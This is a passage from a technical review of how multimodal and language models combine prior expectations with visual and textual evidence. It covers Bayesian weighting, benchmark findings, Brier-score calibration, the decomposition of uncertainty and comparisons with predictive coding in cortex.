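Newer proprietary models followed expectation less often. When a clean picture conflicted with expectation, GPT-6.1 Sol's answer matched the picture 90% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5's 92% and Gemini 4 Argon's 95%. Picture clarity affected the answers of all three, but the prior's weight was reliably above zero only in GPT-6.1 Sol. That test used the open models' average prior because the companies' interfaces do not return usable log-odds for each model's own prior. Gemini does return some token probabilities, and when the prior was calculated from those, its weight was indistinguishable from zero.

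### How much weight the prior should have

An ideal observer gives the prior log-odds a weight of 1, whereas the fitted values of b run from 0.09 to 0.24. Because b describes how the prior changes the image's win rate, which also depends on how much the pictures differ, these low values do not by themselves show that the models severely underuse the prior.

Suppose an ideal observer always gives the answer with the higher log-odds, and the experimenter does not measure how the evidence varies between pictures, which has a standard deviation of 5. Strengthening the prior by 1 changes the answer only for pictures whose evidence outweighed the prior by less than 1. A logistic regression on these answers would estimate the prior's weight as b ≈ 1.8/5 = 0.36, although the observer gave the prior its full weight. With a standard deviation of 9, b would be about 0.2.

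A fairer test uses the log-odds themselves. For each of ten models, Vankadaru and DuTell used linear regression to predict the log-odds with the picture from the log-odds without it, and found slopes of 0.57 to 0.88. Seven of the slopes were reliably below 1. The models seem to give the prior less than its full weight, but the shortfall is far smaller than one would infer from b.

Noise in the measured prior could partly explain why the slope is below 1. If the true priors have a variance of 9 and measurement adds errors with a variance of 1, the fitted slope will be 9/10 of the true one. To estimate this effect, Vankadaru and DuTell measured the prior in three LLaVA models with five phrasings, such as starting the statement with "Fact:". The disagreement between phrasings would shrink a slope by only 5% to 9%, so LLaVA-1.5's slope of 0.66 would become 0.69 after correction. This estimate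 misses any error that all five phrasings share, such as an effect of leaving out the picture. An ideal observer could also have a slope below 1 if the pictures that contradict strong expectations happened to be the clearest ones.

The clarity term is further from the theory. In the Gaussian model, an observation y with precision τ favours x₁ over x₂ by

τ × [(y − x₂)² − (y − x₁)²]/2

which is proportional to τ, not to its logarithm. If a clean picture provides evidence of +8, a blur of radius 2 should reduce this to +1.6 and a blur of radius 8 to +0.12. Evidence that shrinks in this way approaches zero, and the observer falls back on the prior. Log τ has no lower limit, so in the fitted equation a picture too blurred to show anything counts as strong evidence for the parrot.

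The values of τ are also nominal. To measure the effect of blur more directly, Vankadaru and DuTell used CLIP, the image encoder inside the LLaVA models, which can score how well a caption fits a picture. At a blur of radius 8, CLIP's margin in favor of the correct caption was still 75% of its original size, while τ had fallen to 1.5%. But replacing τ with this margin did not improve the predictions. The results support the claim that models give clearer pictures more weight, but not that they weight pictures by their precision. Vankadaru and DuTell say they did not test for optimal weighting.

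They also changed the prior directly by adding a sentence to the prompt. When the sentence said that the expected answer was the normal one, the share of cases in which the three LLaVA models followed the image fell from about 74% to between 16% and 19%. When it said that the picture showed something unusual, the share rose to between 76% and 79%. Both changes were in the right direction, but the fall was 2.5 to 4.3 times as large as predicted from the measured shift in the prior. Including an answer in the prompt evidently does more than change the prior, perhaps because the model can copy the answer.

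### Measuring the evidence in each picture

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman avoided the problem of a nominal τ by measuring the evidence separately for every item. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, each question came with a passage and an image that supported different answers, such as a grey sky in the passage and a blue one in the image. They recorded a model's log-odds for the passage's answer four times: with the question alone (π₀), with the passage, with the image, and with both. Subtracting π₀ from the second and third values gives the evidence from the text, e_T, and from the image, e_V. The prediction for the fourth is

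log-odds with both = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π₀

An ideal observer who treats the passage and the image as independent evidence gives both a weight of 1. Suppose π₀ is −1, and the total is +4 with the passage alone and −4 with the image alone. Subtracting π₀ gives e_T = +5 and e_V = −3, so the ideal total is −1 + 5 − 3 = +1, which favours the passage. A model with a text weight of 0.6 and an image weight of 1 has a total of −1 + 3 − 3 = −1, so it follows the image.

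Barua and colleagues corrupted images by blurring them and passages by replacing words. They fitted the text and image weights using items with at most one corrupted source, then predicted the models' answers to new items with both sources corrupted. R² was 0.80 to 0.86 for three of the four models and 0.69 for Gemma-3-4B. Fixing both weights at 1 lowered R² by 0.14 to 0.32, and assuming that the model follows the more confident source lowered it by 0.22 to 0.35. Adding an interaction between text and image raised R² by at most 0.001.

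These weights also predicted answers almost as well as refitted ones when the researchers switched to other kinds of corruption, such as covering parts of the image. This test matters because free weights make a theory easier to fit, as critics of Bayesian models complain, and the predictions could have failed. "Biased Bayesian" seems a fair description of the behaviour, because the models add log-odds as Bayes' rule requires but give the sources the wrong weights.

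The researchers also fitted a separate weight for the prior, which was close to 1 in three of the models and 0.53 to 0.66 in Qwen3.5-4B. These weights are much nearer the ideal than b, and they agree better with the slopes that Vankadaru and DuTell found for log-odds. However, Barua and colleagues never changed a prior while keeping the evidence fixed, so the priors differed only because the questions did.

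Their equation also separates the strength of the evidence from the weight the model gives it. The passages stated their answers outright, and the average text evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image evidence. Qwen3.5-4B gave text only 0.56 to 0.68 times the weight it gave images, yet it still leaned towards the text in questions about real-world scenes, so counting how often its answers followed each source would have wrongly suggested that it gave text more weight.

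### Combining two estimates

Precision weighting is easier to test when the answer is a number. In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) asked nine models to estimate quantities such as the position of a marker on a line from text, an image or both. As in the earlier Gaussian example, the best weighted average weights each source by its share of the total precision.

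In a task about the lengths of lines, many of the models gave an image less weight after the researchers blurred it. In a maze task, GPT-5 Mini gave the image too much weight. It worked out distances almost perfectly from text, so it should have nearly disregarded the image. Llama-4 Maverick was more accurate than the ideal weighted average of its sources. This is possible because that average is only the best linear rule, and a model may combine them non-linearly.

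Ma and colleagues also scored how often a model's reliance on the prior increased when it should. This score is weaker evidence of spontaneous Bayesian behaviour than the cue weights, because one of the five manipulations it covers was an instruction to behave like a Bayesian observer.

### How far the image moves the answer

ViSiP-Bench, a set of 4,500 multiple-choice questions about rare but real scenes, turns the effect of adding an image into a score. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, define its Visual Information Gain as

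VIG = log-odds of the correct answer with the image − log-odds without it

In the pirate example, the sharp picture raised an ideal observer's log-odds for the eagle from −3.0 to +0.9. This gain of 3.9 equals the evidence term in Bayes' rule. In a model that weights images incorrectly, the gain depends on both the evidence and the weight, and we can't separate the two from a single gain.

A large gain does not guarantee a correct answer either. A model that moves from a probability of 0.001 to 0.4 gains 6.5 and may still answer wrongly, while one that moves from 0.2 to 0.9 gains only 3.6. The benchmark therefore also reports prior adherence, which is how often a model keeps its own wrong answer from the test without an image. Using each model's own answer matters because agreement between models' priors fell below 80%.

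The paper's abstract states that prior adherence "does not improve with scale", but the overall results mostly show that it does:

| Model | Prior adherence | Average VIG |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-2B | 52% | 4.4 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 30% | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 63% | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 26% | – |

The claim holds only for some categories of question. Step-by-step reasoning made Qwen3-VL-8B worse, raising its adherence from 43% to 48%.

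Tests without images can also show how well a model can do from expectation alone. In *Ill-Posed by Design*, Meivar, Perek and colleagues (2026) asked for the sizes of objects in photographs, which a single photograph does not fully determine. On 331 questions about cluttered scenes, ChatGPT 5.5 came within 10% of the true size 36.9% of the time without seeing the photographs. The best of twelve open vision-language models managed 30.8% with them, and a person managed 39.3%. On a larger set of simpler photographs, two of the open models, Qwen3.5-397B and Qwen3-VL-235B, beat ChatGPT. Because these comparisons are between different models, they do not show that the open ones learned nothing from the photographs.

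Most of the models did use the photographs. When Meivar and colleagues covered everything except one object, eight of the twelve models were reliably less accurate if the visible object was not the one in the question. Distorting the perspective of the whole scene made little difference. The models apparently used the photograph to recognise the object and then gave a size typical of such objects. If so, the image helps select which stored expectation applies, and a gain from adding the image can include the effect of knowledge from training.

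### From the picture to the answer

Vankadaru and DuTell traced where in the image the evidence comes from and when it reaches the answer. Most of it came from the object that contradicts the prior, such as the eagle. Blurring only that object lowered the log-odds for the image's answer by 0.59 to 1.91, whereas greying out an equal area elsewhere lowered them by at most 0.13. When the whole picture was blurred, restoring only the object raised the image's win rate by 10 to 35 percentage points. Sharpening the object in an already clear picture did not help in any of the nine models tested, so editing a clear photograph is unlikely to stop a model from overriding it.

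To trace the colour evidence through the layers, the researchers replaced the model's activations with those from a greyscale copy of the image, either at the positions that hold the image or at the position where the model gives its answer. In early layers, replacing the activations at the image positions reproduced the full effect of removing the colour. In late layers, replacing them at the answer position reproduced the full effect in most models. The two effects were equal at between 53% and 74% of the network's depth.

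Such a crossing has to occur somewhere, because the evidence starts at the image and ends at the answer. The crossing occurred at about the same depth when the picture agreed with the model's expectation, which is more informative. The models seem to have no separate route for conflicts between picture and expectation, and an observer following Bayes' rule would not need one.

In each model, Vankadaru and DuTell identified the 20 attention heads that contribute most to the answer that matches the image, then removed their influence by replacing their outputs with average values. In seven of the eight architectures, this caused the model to switch to the answer that matches prior expectation in 4% to 25% of the cases where it had followed the image, and doing the same to random sets of heads had a much smaller effect.

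Amplifying the heads was less successful. Tripling the difference between their outputs and the average switched the model's answer from the prior's to the image's in only 12% to 33% of the conflicts where it had followed the prior. On a second set of conflicts, this worked better than amplifying random heads in only five of nine models, and it also switched too many answers away from the image's. Amplification can help only if the heads already carry evidence for the image's answer, so these failures don't show whether the model missed the eagle or detected it through other heads.

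### Unseen or outweighed

Asking the model about the picture distinguishes these possibilities more directly. In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used captions with a missing word, such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach". From the text alone, a model may expect "volleyball", but in the photograph the women are playing soccer and the men are playing volleyball. The researchers selected cases where a model kept its wrong word after receiving the photograph, then asked it simpler questions.

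Depending on the model, 64% to 93% of answers correctly confirmed that soccer was being played, and 74% to 89% correctly confirmed who was playing what. Only 16% to 30% correctly denied the false alternative, that the women were playing volleyball and the men soccer. Fang and colleagues conclude that expectation can override the right evidence even when a model recognises it.

The correct answer was "yes" to all the questions with high scores and "no" to all those with low scores, so a model that usually says "yes" would produce the same pattern. This is plausible because Vankadaru and DuTell found that, on a set of yes-or-no questions about natural photographs, the LLaVA models' answers without a picture were mostly a default "yes" or "no".

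More convincing evidence comes from a comparison with cases where the photograph had corrected the model's first guess. In those cases, the models rejected the false alternative 53% to 61% of the time, and a fixed tendency to say "yes" cannot explain why they did so much better. The models apparently often detect the soccer in the picture without ruling out what they expected to see. This differs from both possibilities in the pirate example, because the model has part of the evidence but not the part that would decide the answer.

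### The same fact in words and in pictures

The form of the evidence also affects how often a model follows it. When Vankadaru and DuTell replaced each picture with a sentence stating the picture's answer, the three LLaVA models gave that answer 95% to 98% of the time, compared with about 75% for the picture. A plain statement may be stronger evidence than a picture that the model has to interpret. But the sentence also repeated the statement the model had to complete, with the answer filled in, so the model could succeed by copying. The heads that contributed most to the answer were mostly different for the picture and the sentence, though they overlapped more than chance would predict.

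Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, made a better controlled comparison. They always gave the false statement as text and varied only whether they named its subject or showed it in an image. For example, a prompt might place a famous building in the wrong country, then name the building or show a photograph, and ask where it is. They used only subjects the model could recognise and facts it knew.

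Gemma-3-12B gave the stored country for 2% of buildings when given their names and 83% when given images of them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the true artist for 4% of artworks when given their names and 52% when given images. The gap varied widely between models and kinds of fact, and was small in Gemma-3-27B. An ideal observer that had recognised a building would give the same answer in both cases, so the strength of the prior and the evidence cannot easily explain the gap.

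Paraselli and colleagues propose that it comes from timing. When a model processes the name of a building, feed-forward networks in the early and middle layers add stored facts about the building to the residual stream. If the prompt contains a conflicting statement, attention to that statement suppresses this step. When the researchers blocked this attention, the models moved strongly towards their stored answers. Putting back the feed-forward outputs from a normal run largely cancelled the change, as expected if the attention works by suppressing those outputs.

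With photographs, blocking the same attention had little effect. The researchers argue that the models recognise the building at a later layer, so the suppression comes too late and the stored fact still influences the answer. Removing the feed-forward outputs at the image positions made the models follow the false statement more often, which supports this explanation. Step-by-step reasoning barely narrowed the gap, but adding more visual information to the prompt reduced it. How much a model relies on stored knowledge can therefore depend on the layer at which it recognises something, even when the prior and the evidence are the same.

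## What calibration and uncertainty estimates can and cannot show

Measuring how far an image or a document moved a model's answer takes several runs, with and without the evidence. Most users have just one answer, sometimes with a probability attached. A model is well calibrated if, for example, events it gives a probability of 0.7 happen 70% of the time. A model can be perfectly calibrated without using the input at all, so good calibration doesn't show that its probabilities came from the input.

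### Calibration without evidence

Suppose that 30% of a hospital's scans show a certain disease. A model that gives every scan a probability of 0.3 is perfectly calibrated, even if it never processes an image. A second model gives half the scans a probability of 0.5 and the other half 0.1, and the disease is present in 50% of the first group and 10% of the second. This model is also perfectly calibrated, but its answers are far more useful to a doctor. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) makes the same point about weather forecasts, where the long-run frequency of rain is always a calibrated forecast but not an informative one.

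The Brier score distinguishes the two. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the disease is present and 0 if not, so lower is better. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three parts, which Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, derives more simply:

Brier score = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

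Each group k contains the nₖ cases, out of N, that received the probability pₖ. The disease is present in a fraction oₖ of the group and a fraction ō of all cases. The first sum measures miscalibration, and the second measures resolution, which is large when the groups have very different rates of disease. The last term depends only on the base rate and here equals 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

The first model has one group, whose rate equals the base rate, so its resolution is 0. The second model's resolution is ½(0.5 − 0.3)² + ½(0.1 − 0.3)² = 0.04. The table adds a third model, which separates the same two groups but gives them probabilities that are too low.

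| Probabilities given | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 for every scan | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 and 0 | 0.085 | 0.04 | 0.255 |

The third model has the worst score, but replacing its 0.1 with 0.5 and its 0 with 0.1 would make it as good as the second. No such relabelling would help the first model, because it gives every scan the same number. Bröcker proves more generally that if one forecaster's information is enough to reproduce another's forecasts statistically, the first forecaster has at least as much resolution. Resolution therefore reflects information about individual cases rather than whether the numbers are on the right scale, which is all that calibration reflects.

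### Where resolution comes from

Resolution shows that a model's probabilities vary with something relevant about the case, but that may not be the evidence of interest. The second model could have taken its 0.5 and 0.1 from the patients' referral letters without using the scans. If the letters supply the prior and the scans supply the evidence, all of the model's resolution would then come from the prior.

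A different reference forecast can separate the two. Siegert shows that resolution is the Brier score of a reference forecast minus the Brier score of the model's recalibrated forecasts. The reference is usually the base rate, but it can be any forecast available without the model. If the reference is a forecast based on the letters, the second model's resolution is 0.17 − 0.17 = 0. Siegert applied a related score to a system that predicts European summer temperatures. Its resolution fell from 0.079 to 0.043 degrees when the reference changed from the long-run distribution to a forecast based on the previous summer. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) similarly compares language models' forecasts with the base rate within each group of questions, because a low Brier score does not show how much a model extracted from a question.

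Resolution also depends on which event the probability describes. Suppose a model reads the scans well and is right 90% of the time, whether it answers "disease" or "no disease". Its probabilities of disease are 0.9 and 0.1, which have a resolution of 0.12. Its confidence in its own answer is always 0.9, which has a resolution of 0. Tests of language models often score confidence in the answer, so a model can have low resolution on them even when its answers depend on the evidence.

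Even a well-chosen resolution describes a set of answers rather than any single answer. If every probability occurs only once, each group contains a single case, and oₖ is either 0 or 1. The formula then gives the maximum resolution of 0.21, even for a model that picks its probabilities at random. Larger groups avoid this problem but can mix answers that the model reached in different ways. One patient may get 0.5 because of the letter alone, and another because a worrying scan outweighed a reassuring letter. An answer of 0.3 adds nothing to resolution, even if it resulted from strong evidence on both sides cancelling out.

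### Calibration of current models

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the technical reports of nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results. Other researchers have measured calibration, and their results show that a better-calibrated model can have worse resolution, meaning it is worse at separating likely from unlikely events. On the forecasting questions in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5 Mini was slightly better calibrated than GPT-5, with a miscalibration of 0.015 against 0.018. But GPT-5 had better resolution (0.076 against 0.067), which mattered more for the total score.

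*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* reports real cases like the third model in the table. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Qwen3 judged scientific claims, half of them true, after receiving evidence. All three gave true claims higher probabilities than false ones more often than chance, but their Brier scores were worse than they would have been from always answering 0.5. The main problem was calibration, and instructing the models to start from a prior of 0.5 helped somewhat. This suggests that part of the error came from a poor prior. But the instruction also made the models slightly worse at separating true claims from false ones, so it did more than correct the prior.

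Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, usually harms calibration. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open models on multiple-choice questions before and after post-training. They measured calibration error as the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten ranges of confidence.

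| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, assistant | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The calibration error for Gemma 3 4B is about the same as that of a model that assigned 100% confidence to every answer and was right 58% of the time. On average, calibration error rose by 15.8 percentage points. Most of that increase came from the training itself, and only 2.7 points came from the chat format.

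Worse calibration after post-training does not show that the models rely more on their priors. Suppose post-training only tripled every log-odds. In the pirate example, the prior's −3.0 and the picture's +3.9 would become −9.0 and +11.7, and the probability of an eagle would rise from 0.71 to 0.94. The model would be badly overconfident, but the prior and the picture would still contribute in the same proportion. Real post-training may change that proportion too, but calibration error cannot show whether it does.

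Post-training can also improve calibration if it rewards accurate probabilities. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* reports that models trained this way did better than a constant answer of 0.5 in every field tested. Their calibration carried over to new fields, but their ability to tell true claims from false ones did not, presumably because that takes knowledge of each field. The best-calibrated versions did not have the best Brier score. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) reports that similar improvements in the Brier score can come from different combinations of less bias, more information and less random noise.

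### Uncertainty that more data could remove

A probability of 0.5 may describe a coin known to be fair or a coin about which almost nothing is known. More tosses would help in the second case but not in the first. Statisticians call the uncertainty that more data could remove epistemic and the rest aleatoric. Let y be the outcome, x the question, D the data so far and θ the unknown facts about the process, such as the coin's probability of heads. Then

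H[y | x, D] = E(H[y | x, θ]) + I(y; θ | x, D)

H is entropy, and the left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the entropy that would remain on average if θ were known. The second is the mutual information between y and θ, which is how much knowing θ would reduce the entropy on average.

The two coin observers who both predicted 0.5 have the same total uncertainty, 0.693 nats, but it divides differently into irreducible and removable parts. For the observer who had seen one head in two tosses, 0.583 nats are irreducible and 0.110 are removable. For the observer who had seen twenty heads in forty, 0.681 are irreducible and 0.012 are removable.

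For an observer who starts with a uniform prior and sees n tosses, the removable uncertainty is about 1/(2(n + 3)) nats, so it is closely related to belief weight. A language model that treats 64 tosses as if they were 26 has a removable uncertainty of about 0.017 nats instead of 0.007.

However, the removable part of the uncertainty is a poor guide to how much of a belief comes from the prior. A uniform prior counts as two imaginary tosses, so it makes up about 5% of the belief of the observer who has seen forty tosses. Another observer might start with a prior worth 42 tosses, half of them heads, and see no tosses. Both give heads a probability of 0.5 and have 0.012 nats of removable uncertainty, but the second observer's belief comes entirely from the prior. For the same reason, a model that is almost certain of "parrot" from expectation alone has very little uncertainty of either kind.

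### Estimating the split with imagined data

Calculating the two parts directly requires a distribution over θ, which a language model does not provide. Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, use imagined data instead. They take an invented question z, obtain the model's probabilities for its possible answers u, add each answer to the prompt as if it were real, and measure the entropy of the model's prediction for the original question. The average is

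V = E(H[y | x, z, u, D])

If the model is Bayesian, an imagined answer cannot reduce uncertainty by more than knowing θ would. V is therefore an upper bound on the irreducible uncertainty, and the total uncertainty minus V is a lower bound on the removable uncertainty. To tighten the bounds, Jayasekera and colleagues try several invented questions, often small variations on the original, and keep the lowest V.

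The bounds can still be very loose. For the observer with two tosses, an imagined toss moves the prediction to 0.6 or 0.4, either of which has an entropy of 0.673. This gives a lower bound of 0.020 on the removable uncertainty, whose true value is 0.110. For the observer with forty tosses, the bound is 0.0003 and the true value is 0.012. The first observer has about nine times as much removable uncertainty as the second, but its bound is about 75 times as large. Imagining more tosses at once would tighten the bounds, but the method uses only one invented question at a time to save computation.

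The method also depends on the model being roughly Bayesian. Imagining data should leave the model's average prediction unchanged, but language models often violated this martingale property in the coin experiments. To satisfy it more closely, Jayasekera and colleagues average predictions over different orders of the examples and discard the invented questions that shift the average prediction most. Because this cut-off is relative, some questions are always kept, however far the model is from Bayesian.

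The results looked right in simple tests. When Qwen2.5-14B classified points on a line from 15 examples, the removable part of its uncertainty grew with distance from the examples, and the irreducible part peaked at the boundary between the classes. In a game with five buttons, a program used the model's uncertainty to decide which buttons to explore. Using only the removable part instead of the total reduced losses in the worst runs in all six settings and reduced average losses in four.

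The results were weaker for detecting questions from an unfamiliar dataset. The removable part beat total uncertainty in four of six pairs of datasets, but it did worse than guessing in three of the six. It is hard to tell whether the loose bound, the model's departures from Bayes' rule or the similarity of the datasets is responsible.

Published figures are also hard to compare because researchers define aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty differently. Jayasekera and colleagues point out that Ling and colleagues swap the two names, so the 0.583 nats above would be epistemic under Ling and colleagues' definition. Huo and colleagues count ambiguity in the question as aleatoric and what remains after clarification as epistemic. For example, if someone asks who won the World Cup without giving a year, a follow-up question would settle which year they meant, but knowing more about football would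 not.

Part of the conflict is about what counts as "more data". A blurred picture of a bird leaves uncertainty that no amount of training would remove but a second photograph of the bird might, so whether that uncertainty is reducible depends on whether a second photograph is an option.

### Revising a first answer

A model's initial probabilities can be well calibrated even if it responds badly to new evidence. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested this mainly on Gemma 3 12B in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. The model chose between two latitudes for a city, and the researchers calculated its confidence from the logits, which they divided by 3.3 to improve calibration. The figures here come from the preprint; *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in 2026.

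A second prompt then offered advice from another language model, which did not really exist. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blank, and the prompt gave the adviser's accuracy, from 50% to 100%. The prompt also either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx". (This would not work with people, who would remember having answered.)

An ideal observer can treat the adviser's accuracy as the likelihood. Suppose the model is 80% confident, which gives odds of 4 to 1, and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The odds become 4 × 3/7 ≈ 1.7, so confidence should fall to 63% and the model should keep its answer. In general, it should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence.

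With its first answer hidden and no advice, Gemma's final confidence matched the ideal almost exactly. When opposing advice arrived, it gave way far too easily:

| Adviser's accuracy | Confidence below which an ideal observer switches | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The first row is striking because an adviser who is right half the time on a two-way question provides no information. On average, opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have, while supporting advice changed it 1.095 times as much. In the example with 80% confidence, an update 2.58 times the correct size would lower confidence to 37%, and the model would switch its answer.

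Some of this asymmetry could come from measuring updates in probabilities, because confidence of 0.8 can rise by at most 0.2. But if Gemma overweighted supporting advice by the same factor in log-odds, the second ratio in this example would be about 1.6, so this limit is probably not the whole explanation. The ideal observer may also give the advice too much weight. According to the prompt, the adviser had learned from the same data, so its mistakes would probably overlap with Gemma's.

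Showing Gemma its first answer had the opposite effect. It changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when the first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. With no advice, seeing the first answer left Gemma overconfident by 0.21, as if its own answer were new evidence.

Kumaran and colleagues ruled out simple copying with questions about which of two numbers is even. When they replaced the model's correct first answer with the wrong one, the model changed the wrong answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when they showed its real answer. The model's attachment to a visible first answer also disappeared when the prompt attributed that answer to another language model. GPT-4o and o1-preview showed the same attachment, but all these models are now old.

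Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a related bias in their six open models. They presented each of the four options in a multiple-choice question as either the model's own answer or the user's, then asked the model how likely that option was to be correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the option was presented as the model's own, depending on how they asked, although the model had not necessarily chosen it. Presenting the options as the user's answers lowered calibration error by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, without retraining.

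## Where a trained transformer resembles cortical inference and where it does not

A language model that grows more confident after reading its own answer is using its output as input. Cortex has other ways of feeding its conclusions back, and this is one of several differences that raise doubts about applying theories of perception to transformers. Some of these differences mean that what a researcher wants to measure is absent from a transformer, while others only mean that it must be measured differently.

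Most comparisons are between a real transformer and a theory of cortex. One such theory, predictive coding, holds that cortex has error units and stored precisions, but neural recordings only partly support the wiring it proposes. Resemblance is also easy to overstate. Serre and Pavlick, in *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025), discuss Centaur, a language model fine-tuned to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Centaur outperformed classical cognitive models, but in some cases it predicted choices accurately from patterns in the sequence of choices, without any information about the task. Nair and Phillips, in *Across the Levels of Analysis* (2026), similarly argue that a language model's probabilities are not enough to explain prediction in human language.

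### Feedback through text

Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* that every area of the neocortex that sends a forward connection to another area receives one back. In predictive coding, the areas exchange predictions and errors until their estimates settle.

Within a transformer, information only moves up the layers. Layer 5 cannot use a result computed in layer 30, even at a later position, because attention in layer 5 reads only the output of layer 4. The result can reach the lower layers only through a generated token. Qwen3-8B has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, so one token carries at most about 17 bits, whereas the residual stream at each position holds 4,096 numbers.

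This narrow channel can still make a large difference. Li and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's estimates followed a record of 64 coin tosses with a slope of only 0.20, but with a slope of 0.96 after the model counted the heads in writing. Writing also helped the model go from a summary to a prediction of the next outcome. Its predictions followed the summary with a slope of 0.27, or 1.03 after it wrote out sixteen imagined tosses.

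Measurement is still possible without feedback loops, and their absence makes patching easier to interpret, because changing a late layer leaves the earlier ones as they were, whereas changing one cortical area can alter the areas that drive it. Written reasoning needs a different method, because the model's own sentences become input to its answer. Suppose blurring a picture lowers the log-odds for "eagle" by 2.3 when the model writes new reasoning, but by only 0.3 when the researcher keeps the original reasoning. Most of the blur's effect then passed through the text, and a measurement that held the text fixed would miss it.

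### Inference in a single sweep

A system can also approximate inference without loops. In amortised inference, a network learns from many examples to produce an approximate posterior directly, so it does not have to search for one each time it receives a new input. The variational autoencoder does this.

The earlier Gaussian example shows how. With a prior of mean 0 and variance 4, and an observation y with variance 1, each step of predictive coding changed the guess m to

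0.75m + 0.2y

A network could perform one such step per layer. For y = 5, three layers would reach 2.31 and twelve would reach 3.87, close to the exact answer of 4. But a network that learns its weights needs only one layer, which multiplies y by 0.8. *Accelerating Hierarchical Sparse Predictive Coding with Hybrid Amortized Inference* (2026) describes an established method of this kind, LISTA, which turns the iterations of a slow algorithm into layers and learns their parameters. Standard predictive coding networks need several steps per input, so deep ones take a lot of computation and are sometimes unstable.

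If the noise variance rises to 4, the right answer falls to 2.5, but the one-layer network still gives 4 unless its input contains a cue to the noise and it has learned to use that cue. A predictive coding circuit would only have to change one precision. A researcher also can't find the prior's variance by inspecting the learned weight of 0.8, because a prior variance of 8 with a noise variance of 2 gives the same weight. The researcher can still measure how heavily the network weights the evidence by changing y and observing the output.

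### Errors and additions

Suppose the guess in this example has reached 2. The observation pulls it up with a force of 3, and the prior pulls it down with a force of 0.5. Error units would carry both numbers, but a residual stream needs to carry only the resulting change in the guess, which is +0.5 at the earlier step size.

At the final guess of 4, the prior and the evidence pull equally in opposite directions, so the guess doesn't change. It also doesn't change when the observation, the prior mean and the guess are all 0. A small addition to the residual stream can therefore mean either agreement or a balanced conflict. We can't infer the strength of each pull from the size of a layer's addition, but we can still vary the prior and the evidence separately and compare the outputs. Electrode recordings from cortex could distinguish agreement from balanced conflict only if cortex has the separate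 error units that predictive coding describes.

Predictive coding, as Rao and colleagues explain, uses prediction errors both to revise the current estimate and to change connections. A transformer language model uses them in training, but only to change its weights. When the trained model runs, the next token arrives as input. The network could compute an error from that token, because attention can bring in activations from the position that produced the prediction, but the architecture doesn't require it to.

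### Where reliability is kept

In predictive coding, precision is a quantity in the circuit that scales each error. The language models in the coin experiments instead seem to compute how firm a belief should be by rereading the evidence when a question arrives. This difference comes closest to preventing measurement, because if no activation contains the belief's weight before the question, no probe at that point can find it. Researchers can still measure the weight by adding new tosses and recording how far the answer moves.

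Engineers can build a stored estimate of reliability into a network. *Affinity Is Not Enough* (Wong, 2026) does this for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router chooses the sub-networks, or experts, that process each token. Wong's router keeps a running average of each expert's squared error and multiplies the expert's score by the inverse of that average, called its precision. In a small test, the most reliable expert had a precision of 13.5 and the least reliable 0.43. When these two experts swapped noise levels partway through, the final loss was 0.154 with an ordinary router and 0.073 with Wong's.

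Anyone can read these precisions directly, but they describe experts inside the network, not the document or picture it is processing. Calculating them also requires the correct answers, which are usually unavailable when someone uses a model.

Brains may not weigh evidence as the theory describes either. Li and colleagues cite Griffin and Tversky's 1992 finding that people's confidence depends more on how one-sided the evidence is than on how much of it there is. The mice that averaged their own recent choices were also using a shortcut. So a language model that gives the wrong weight to 64 tosses differs from an ideal observer, but not necessarily from a brain. Researchers should test both brains and models against simple rules as well as the exact posterior.

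### A moving prior and fixed weights

In predictive coding, each posterior becomes the prior for the next input, whereas a deployed transformer has fixed weights and a context it can reread at every token. Anyone measuring reliance on the prior therefore has to specify which of the two meanings of "prior" they are using.

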